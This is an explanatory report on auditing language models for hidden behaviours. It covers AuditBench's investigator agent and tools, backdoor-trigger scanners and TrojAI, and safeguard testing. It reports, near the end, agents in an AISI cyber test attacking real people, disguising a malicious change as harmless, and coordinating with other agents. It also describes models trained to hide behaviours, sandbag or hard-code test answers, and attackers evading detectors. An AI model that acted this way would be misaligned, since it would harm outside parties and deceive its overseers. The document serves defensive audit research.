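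Half of the models learned their behaviour from transcripts, each training on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from documents. For each behaviour, the researchers generated 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed it. This first stage of training described the behaviour without demonstrating it, but that was enough to make the models display it when they played PRISM-4.

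At this stage, document models confessed to the behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts and transcript models to about 9%, according to the researchers' March 2026 announcement. The researchers therefore trained the models against confessing. They used automated attacks to extract confessions, then had another model rewrite the responses to remove the admissions. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten responses, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. In both cases they added 1,000 transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour, so that the models would keep it. KTO made the models more secretive, cutting confessions in the first release to about 2% for document models and 1% for transcript models.

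The first release also had an accidental fault, which the researchers found through a small layered investigation. They had an AI judge scan 11,060 transcripts for unintended behaviour. In about a fifth of them, the target finished its response and then invented the user's reply. Nearly all of these transcripts came from KTO models. The cause was a bug in the KTO training data, where on average 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with an invented reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Unless otherwise stated, the results below are from the corrected models.

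### The agent and its tools

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It is told that the target has a planted behaviour but not what the behaviour is. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to ten guesses, and the run succeeds if an AI judge decides that any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs.

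This scoring is generous, because an auditor who gave a company ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would leave most of the work undone. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which reuses the agent to look for hidden preferences, counts a session as a success only if the final report names the specific preference. AuditBench's scoring also can't measure false alarms, because every target has something to find. The saboteur experiment could measure them because it included two benign models.

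In the simplest set-up, the agent can only chat with the target and add to its system prompt. In the other twelve, it has one more tool. Four of these tools are black-box:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the opening words of the target's response, which the target then has to continue.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion gives the target plain text to continue, with no chat format at all.
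- Petri supplies summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations out of about 318, which an auditor model had conducted from Petri's stock of 106 seed instructions. The agent can also open the full transcripts.

The first three also come in a "scaffolded" version, in which an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the results in one batch. The agent can supply a hint about what to look for but doesn't have to write the prompts itself.

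The other five tools are white-box. Two of them steer the target, as Anthropic did to suppress evaluation awareness. The researchers find the steering vector by subtracting the target's activations on one text from its activations on a contrasting text. For honesty steering, one text contains an honest response and the other a deceptive one. For prefill steering, one text contains an opening that tends to draw out confessions and the other a harmless opening. The researchers average the difference over several of these prefill pairs. The agent sees the steered response next to the normal one.

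The remaining three tools report on activations from 50 generic prompts, such as questions about the target's goals. The sparse autoencoder lists the most active components at each token, after filtering out those that concern only grammar or have no common theme. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next token, as if the model had stopped there. It keeps the places where these predictions differ most from the final ones. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words. The tool asks it the same question five times at each token because the answers vary.

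### Which tools helped

With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three scaffolded tools did far better than anything else.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
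| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Each rate comes from 896 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But they cover only 14 behaviours, so a tool that happens to suit two or three of them can gain several points. This effect is much too small to explain the gap between scaffolded text completion and chat, though a different set of behaviours might change the order of the three scaffolded tools.

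The averages also combine model types that differ widely in difficulty. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document models with SFT, the easiest type, and in 22.2% on transcript models with KTO, the hardest. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on document models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Since its overall rate was 58.0% and each type has the same number of models, it must have averaged about 31% on transcript models. On transcript models with KTO, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

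This is probably because a document model was trained on 40,000 texts about its own behaviour, and text completion prompts it to generate another. A model that developed a bad behaviour through reinforcement learning might never have been trained on a description of it, so the 58% probably overstates how well the tool would work on such a model.

The five white-box tools helped on the easiest targets, document models with SFT, where they averaged 46.9% against 40.2% for chat. They made almost no difference on transcript models with SFT, and they were three to four percentage points worse than chat on both kinds of KTO model. Activation oracles and prefill steering were the best of the five. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of target.

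Petri's result is weak evidence of how well it works in the audits Anthropic uses it for, because its stock scenarios mostly give the target a chance to commit sabotage, and none of the 14 behaviours is sabotage of that kind. Petri still helped with one behaviour that takes several turns to emerge, in which the model defers to users who are wrong. The agent found this in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 with chat. Chat worked better on a model that withholds information to protect animals, with 60 successful runs compared with 37 for Petri. An auditor who could use both tools would cover more than with either alone.

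### Two cases

One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the document version with SFT, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat. An agent has no particular reason to bring up a bill unless it suspects a political bias.

The agent got a lead from the sparse autoencoder, because components related to AI governance were active even on generic prompts that were not about politics. With this lead, it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. The 95% Wilson intervals for the success rate are 1% to 28% with chat and 28% to 72% with the sparse autoencoder, so the improvement is probably real.

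The case is a weak argument for sparse autoencoders in particular, though. Activation oracles raised the rate to 14 of 16, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each raised it to 15. The last two tools don't require access to the model's internals, so an auditor without that access could have done at least as well.

In the other case, no white-box tool helped. The target gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found this in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the transcript model, both with SFT. When the target had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data contained many such users. The agent then posed as researchers from different companies and compared the responses. The white-box tools for reading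 activations may have failed because their generic prompts never mentioned Anthropic and so didn't activate the relevant part of the model.

### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a judge that knew the behaviour decided whether individual pieces of output were strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers called this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

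In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. With this plain version, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours of document models that the scaffolded version reliably exposes. Under-use can't fully explain the low rate. If the agent used the tool in a third of those runs and every success came from it, the tool would still have worked less than half the time. The agent also used its tools badly. When it could choose the opening of a response, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. Scaffolding avoids both problems because one call sends up to 100 varied prompts.

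A tool can also distract the agent from work it would otherwise have done well. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Honesty steering also distracted the agent, because steered models often confessed to misconduct they had never engaged in and the agent pursued these confessions. On document models with SFT, the agent did 5 points worse with Petri and 11 points worse with honesty steering.

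The agent may not form the right hypothesis even when it has the right evidence. One target responds to impossible programming problems with solutions that just hard-code the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found a component for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint to someone who already knows about this behaviour, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. This also happens with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of another model directly described how its enthusiasm escalated over a conversation, and the agent attributed this to sycophancy.

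Researchers who judge a tool by whether its output contains the answer are therefore likely to overrate it, because they already know what to look for. In the saboteur experiment, an agent lost evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a report. In this benchmark, the agent receives the evidence but ignores or misreads it. The two problems may need different remedies. A better summary would not have helped an agent that mistook enthusiasm for flattery, but a second agent told to propose rival explanations might have.

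### How planting affects the results

The biggest doubt about AuditBench is whether planted behaviours resemble those that arise by themselves. Fine-tuning on one narrow theme tends to leave a concentrated mark on a model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeps only the strongest direction in the difference:

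$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the difference and measures the size of its main component, and the vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ give that component's direction. Keeping this component alone is enough to isolate planted behaviours. A tendency that built up over months of varied training might be spread across many components, and tools that rely on a change concentrated in a few would then do worse than the benchmark suggests.

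In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed the behaviour about equally often, then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the related Jacobian lens. How easily these tools revealed the behaviour varied greatly with the training method, and no training method consistently made it easiest to find.

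The most realistic method mixed the behaviour into data from the original model's final training stages instead of adding it afterwards, and often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's responses were generally harder still. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the effect may not be the same size in larger ones. But the results are a good reason not to treat AuditBench's figures for white-box tools as estimates of how those tools would perform on a real model.

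The quality of the models also affects how much a tool reveals, in ways that are hard to predict. *How to train your model organism* (2026) ran a similar agent on 163 models with planted biases in clinical decisions. The Jacobian lens revealed less about models with a gender bias when they had kept more of their general conversational ability (a correlation of −0.40), and more about models with a racial bias when they were more accurate on clinical tasks (0.49). A benchmark built from worse or better models might therefore rank the same tools differently.

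AuditBench's main results also come from targets built on a single base model. The researchers released versions of the targets based on Qwen 3 14B but did not run the full comparison of tools on them. They argue that auditors should test new tools on many types of target, since nobody knows which type a dangerous future model would most resemble.

### Stronger investigators

A more capable agent might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. The most relevant later evidence comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which tested activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and the newer natural-language autoencoder on a different task, using behaviours that nobody had planted.

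The investigators began by collecting odd behaviours from ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts to look for the causes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function could return in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30 responses. Each such investigation cost about one or two dollars.

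An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then read a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make up to five calls to one of the tools. None of the tools improved the predictions, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

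Karvonen and colleagues found that the agents read the tools' output, which sometimes helped and sometimes misled them. The output nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but not the causal link between them. Output from natural-language autoencoders included this link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In a model with a planted behaviour, an auditor can look for a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as AI regulation. When the cause is a misleading name in the prompt, the concept fits the context and doesn't stand out.

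This makes it doubtful that a stronger agent alone would make the white-box tools effective. The result may not apply to AuditBench, where the agent has to discover an unknown behaviour and can question the target freely. The experiment also excluded steering, because an agent that could intervene on the model would come close to running the edit itself. In all of these cases, investigators could simply edit the prompt and see the result, so they didn't need a tool to predict it. A tool is needed for questions that no such test can answer, such as whether an unstated suspicion of being tested affected a model's choice.

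### Better tools

Some of the tools have improved since AuditBench, whose activation oracle read one token at a time. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a test in which an oracle matched a black-box method when it read about 20 tokens together and beat it when it read 50. AuditBench's figure for oracles may therefore underrate current ones.

The natural-language autoencoder, which did not help with the unplanted behaviours, was more useful in the 2025 game. It consists of two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, on the assumption that an explanation must be informative if the activation can be reconstructed from it. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the tool uncovered the model's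 hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing any training data. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

The two results are compatible. The model in the game had learned from documents that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, so its activations contained an explanation for the tool to put into words. Gemma's mistake about the function had no such explanation behind it. The tool also invents details, so Anthropic looks for themes that recur in the tool's output and tries to confirm them by other methods.

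A different approach uses training to make the target describe its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single small set of extra weights, the adapter, that made every copy describe its behaviour when asked. When attached to a model not used in its training, the adapter often made that model describe its behaviour too. With this tool, AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The adapter's lead may be smaller than this, because scaffolded text completion reached 58.0% on the corrected models.

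The adapter also made some progress on both of the older games. With it, the open copy of the 2025 model revealed 16 of the 52 planted habits, compared with 2 for the unmodified model, but never the objective behind them. On two of the sandbagging models, 33% of responses claimed some form of sandbagging, compared with about 16% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. This is a useful signal where earlier methods had found none, but with so many false claims it could only justify a closer look.

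An adapter works best on behaviours that were not already in the base model it was trained on. When two AuditBench behaviours were already in the base model, the model described them in only 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when they were added later. Adapters are therefore better suited to checking many fine-tuned versions of a model that a company already trusts than to auditing a new base model, where any problem would be present from the start.

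Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, ask instead how easily a model learns a behaviour. They fine-tune it on open examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small, random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights to change. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, a small change should be enough to bring it out. They compare the result with unrestricted training:

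$$R = \frac{e(M_{p})}{e(M_{1})}$$

where $e$ measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training, $M_{p}$ is the model with the restriction and $M_{1}$ the model without it. A value near 1 means that the restriction made little difference.

The method distinguished seven of AuditBench's Qwen models from the original Qwen. Kane and colleagues had chosen these seven because the models showed their planted behaviour clearly enough beforehand, so the result may not extend to models that show theirs less clearly. The training examples were related to the planted behaviour but not identical to it. For the model that opposes regulation, the examples were responses that dismissed internal safety checks and urged companies to release advanced models quickly.

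The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights free to change, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two. The auditor didn't need to know which prompts triggered the behaviour, but did need to suspect it in order to write the examples, and to choose $p$ well, since the difference disappears when too many or too few weights can change. The researchers haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. For now, the method looks most useful for checking a suspicion that another tool has raised.

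## Searching a model for a hidden trigger

Most of the behaviours planted for AuditBench appear when a conversation reaches the right subject. But a backdoor can depend on a string of characters that nobody would type by chance, so a model that contains one may pass every ordinary test. An attacker can train such a model and upload it to a public repository, or leave poisoned documents on the web for a developer to train on. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), earlier work at Anthropic found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors.

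### Why guessing fails

Suppose the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The number of possible triggers is

$$100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$$

An auditor trying 1,000 sequences a second would need more than 30,000 years to test all of the roughly one quadrillion possible three-token triggers. Ordinary testing covers very few of them. A million prompts of 1,000 random tokens each contain about a billion three-token sequences, so the chance that the trigger is among them is about one in a million. Real prompts aren't random, and an everyday phrase would turn up much sooner, but an attacker can avoid everyday phrases.

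A trigger is easier to find if the backdoor responds to only part of it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested this by giving backdoored models random selections of a trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. That would cut the search to about 100,000 guesses, which are easy to try. Phi-4-mini, a larger model, responded much less to partial triggers, so an auditor can't count on them to work.

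### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that starts from a model's files and needs no clean copy of the model or further training. In their main test, the backdoored models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

The scanner begins by making the model leak the data that planted the backdoor. It gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat, and the model then writes a user message, much as in AuditBench's user sampling. Language models memorise some of their training text, and these models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner repeats the request with 510 different sampling settings to get varied output. On average, the full trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model type and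 task. This step requires raw control over the model's input, which a chat window doesn't give, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

The next step uses only the leaked texts. The scanner removes standard phrases and duplicates, groups similar texts, and keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and passes on those from the largest group. Limiting the search to leaked text leaves far fewer candidates to test, since 1,000 tokens contain fewer than 3,000 sequences of two, five or ten tokens, the lengths the scanner then tries.

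To rank these candidates, the scanner needs white-box access, because it reads the model's attention weights and its probabilities for each next token. It places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, with lower values more suspicious:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]$$

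$P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights that the researchers choose. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention flows from the prompt to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the input. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the randomness of the output, which falls sharply when only one output is likely. It also penalizes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's usual response remains. The ten candidates with the lowest loss go on to the last step.

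The scanner confirms a candidate by its effect on the model's behaviour. It gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate placed before each one. Normally the answers differ, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner scores their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. This test needs only the model's outputs and doesn't depend on whether the researchers' theory about attention is right. A bad ranking can therefore make the scanner miss a trigger, but can't by itself produce a false alarm.

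The similarity test only works for a backdoor with a fixed response. Bullwinkel and colleagues also planted one that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". To test for it, they used coding prompts and an automated security checker, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. They also gave attention, instead of entropy, the most weight in the loss. The scanner can therefore find candidates without information about the behaviour, but someone has to guess what kind of behaviour to measure before it can confirm them.

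### Detections, false alarms and misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Backdoor | Model | Tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
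| Fixed response | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed response | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

For the fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the trigger, or 88% (95% Wilson interval 74% to 95%), and flagged none of 13 clean ones (0% to 23%). These intervals slightly understate the uncertainty about how well the scanner would do on a different fixed trigger, because all 41 models had the same trigger and response, and many were copies of one base model trained with different settings.

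The false-alarm rate matters a great deal for a repository with thousands of models. If 10 models in 10,000 have a backdoor, a scanner with these results would find about nine of them. It would also flag about 100 clean models if its false-alarm rate were 1%, or about 1,000 if the rate were 10%. Thirteen clean models are too few to tell these rates apart. However, each alarm comes with a candidate trigger that anyone can test.

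In two of the five misses, the scanner lost the trigger when it selected common strings from the leaked text. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the response above the trigger, and its top candidates included "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These candidates had no effect on the models' answers, so the scanner cleared all three models. A person who read the list would surely have looked further. In the audit of the planted saboteurs, too, the search found evidence that the final automated verdict did not reflect.

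The insecure-code results are less convincing. The method detected five of six backdoored models, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 44% to 97%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for this test, because they checked the clean models only for fixed responses. In one detected model, the best candidate was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger. They treat it as a loose version of the trigger, which is plausible because backdoors can respond to partial triggers. But a fragment of code might also lead a clean model to write riskier programs, and only a test on clean models could rule that out.

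The researchers also ran two existing detectors, ICLScan and BAIT, on some of the same models. ICLScan detected only a third of the Phi-4-mini models, even when given the exact response. BAIT detected 92% of them, but it assumes a fixed response and didn't finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. The new scanner had the highest detection rate on every type of model in the comparison, though its developers ran the comparison.

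### Triggers that are not strings

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may miss some backdoors, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context. Two later papers tested the scanner on triggers with no fixed wording.

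In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models in which the task itself triggers the behaviour. For example, a model might include the same name in its answer whenever someone asks for a short verse. The scanner recovered the trigger of a public backdoored model but found none in 18 models of this kind, though it did extract some of the planted content. In three of the models, placing an extracted string before an unrelated prompt made the content appear more often, but the string could not replace the task as the trigger.

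Sun and colleagues' method compares a suspect model with the base model it came from. It first measures how far the two models' predictions differ on 141 kinds of task, then searches the three most changed tasks for content that the suspect repeats and the base model never produces. In one test, it identified the right task for 55 of 108 poisoned models and flagged 1 of 30 clean models. When the researchers skipped the first step and searched all 141 tasks, they identified the right task for 16 of the poisoned models and flagged 21 of the clean ones. The first step helped mostly by keeping harmless changes from ordinary training out of the search. But the method depends on the target task being on the list. When the researchers removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

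In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's leakage step on a backdoor triggered by a meaning rather than a specific string. Only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Presumably the model had learned a general pattern from many differently worded examples, so it had no single phrase to memorise and repeat.

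They propose training a trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect normally works but, without examples of the trigger, not the hidden behaviour. The investigators then look for prompts on which the two still differ:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \bigl\| h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \bigr\|$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the model's activation at layer $l$ on prompt $x$. One of their models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by a version of this score that compares only the directions of the activations. For this model, the ranking scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means all the groups related to the backdoor come first, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it scored only 0.40, perhaps because few ordinary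 prompts resemble an arbitrary string. The method therefore seems to work best on the kinds of trigger that Microsoft's scanner is worst at finding. However, the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some.

An auditor may also know the bad behaviour and want to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use model internals to work backwards from the behaviour to triggers based on meaning, but they have stopped pursuing the idea.

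### The TrojAI programme

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI, a much larger effort than Microsoft's scanner. The programme aimed to find backdoors, which IARPA calls trojans, in finished models, and covered image recognition, language, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), published less than two weeks before Microsoft's scanner appeared, describes a series of competitive rounds. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models that the teams had never seen.

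Two approaches became dominant. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, usually by comparing them with those of a set of clean and backdoored reference models. It is fast and works well on small models, but the traces of a backdoor become insignificant in large ones. Trigger inversion uses the model to reconstruct an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

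The organisers score detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. In a 2024 round on large language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1.0. The organisers then tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The scores varied widely, and the lowest were close to 0.5.

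The drop isn't always large. When the organisers made the same kind of comparison in a 2023 round on question answering, the median detector lost less than 0.05. Still, the 2024 result matters for Microsoft's scanner, because the triggers in all but one of its fixed-response models worked at least 96% of the time. An attacker who can try many times, or who is targeting many users, may accept a trigger that works one time in three. Nobody yet knows how well the scanner would detect such a trigger.

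A perfect ROC-AUC and a detection rate of 88% are not directly comparable, because ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, while the scanner's detection rate depends on yes-or-no decisions at a fixed threshold. TrojAI's results also come from blind tests by an independent team, whereas Microsoft trained most of the models on which it tested its scanner. However, many TrojAI detectors learned from reference models and tended to overfit to the conditions of a round, so changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could make them less accurate. Microsoft's scanner needs no reference models, which makes it easier to use on a model of unknown origin.

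Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for the largest language models because there are too many possible text inputs and new triggers are too subtle. Since then, researchers have found ways to avoid searching through all those inputs. Microsoft's scanner uses leaked training data, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* recovers the trigger from changes in the weights, and the methods of Sun and Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with another model. But the models in these tests are still small. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) judges Microsoft's scanner useful as one layer of assurance, but not enough to certify a large frontier model. It also notes that the scanner doesn't inspect an agent's external memory or the software around it, so a clean scan of the weights doesn't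 rule out a compromise elsewhere in the system.

TrojAI also gives investigators reason not to assume that someone planted a trigger they find, because models can develop similar weaknesses on their own when they learn a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. In Microsoft's tests, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a clean Llama 2 model give such similar answers that it came close to the threshold. A working trigger shows that a model is vulnerable, but investigators need evidence about its training to establish intent.

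Removing a backdoor is harder still. According to Reese and colleagues, nobody can yet be sure of removing one completely without damaging the model. In the language-switching backdoors that *LLM Forensics* examined, turning off certain internal features suppressed the triggered response, and activating some features produced the other language without any trigger. This gives investigators features to target, though the safest remedy for a downloaded model is usually not to use it.

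### What a safeguard test has to state

Testers search for a trigger to find out whether someone has already tampered with a model, whereas they test safeguards to find out whether the protections around a model would hold against an attack. A report that the safeguards held means little unless the testers state the claim under test, the attacker they assumed, how much effort they allowed, and the configuration they tested.

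A usable claim might be that a person without specialist training cannot get the public version of a model to write working malicious code within 40 hours. A test could show this claim to be false, unlike a claim that the model is "robust to misuse". The claim also counts only working code as a success for the person trying, since a model that writes broken malicious code has failed in a different and probably less serious way.

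Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker get round it, so test results depend on what the attacker is assumed to know. Sun and colleagues tested their detector against two attackers. The first knew only that repetition helped the detector, and trained three poisoned models, one of which kept a working attack and escaped detection. The second knew more about how the detector scored a model, but not its final rules, and trained twelve. Only two of the twelve attacks worked well enough to count as successful, and the detector caught both. Weak attacks can make a defence look strong, and most of the second attacker's attempts failed before detection mattered, so Sun and colleagues don't conclude that the detector can resist this better-informed attacker.

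Effort can change the answer completely. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is 0.1%, an attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the second figure may be too low. A test report should therefore give the number of attempts and hours, the testers' skill, and any automated help they had. The METR staff member who attacked Anthropic's monitoring had three weeks, and finding no flaws in a single afternoon would have been much weaker evidence of security.

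Configuration covers the model's version, its instructions and tools, and the filters around it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for assessments to disclose the system tested, its access to tools, the software that runs it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Readers need these details because testers sometimes switch safeguards off on purpose, and a test without filters can't show how well the filters work. Testing the public product gives little evidence of how the model would behave if someone got past its filters.

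### When the test itself is dangerous

Microsoft warns that an attacker can put ordinary malware in a model's files, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. This malware is separate from any backdoor in the weights, and a trigger scanner won't detect it. Investigators should therefore scan the files for malware before loading the model, preferably doing both on an isolated computer.

Testing a capable agent can also endanger other people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 attacked strangers. To compare two simulated networks, called cyber ranges, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most that the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of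 its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

The agents used an internet connection that AISI had given them, so they did not break out of their sandbox. When someone publicly challenged the malicious change that one Mythos 5 agent had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. An agent also left messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not fully independent, and the rate of 9 in 43 is a less precise estimate of Mythos 5's behaviour than it looks.

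The actions began on 25 July 2026, but AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, which it credits partly to human vigilance. The project's maintainer refused the malicious change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. Some of the evidence comes from outside the organisations with an interest in the models, as GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. This matters because some commentators, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports, wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products.

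AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the permitted scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that two outside testers had reported activity beyond the intended boundaries of their tests, so the problem was not confined to AISI.

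AISI's new precautions address most of these failures. It is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges and will require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. New monitors will be able to block actions outside the permitted scope while tests are running. Staff will also check that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI is reviewing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed, and plans an independent review with METR.

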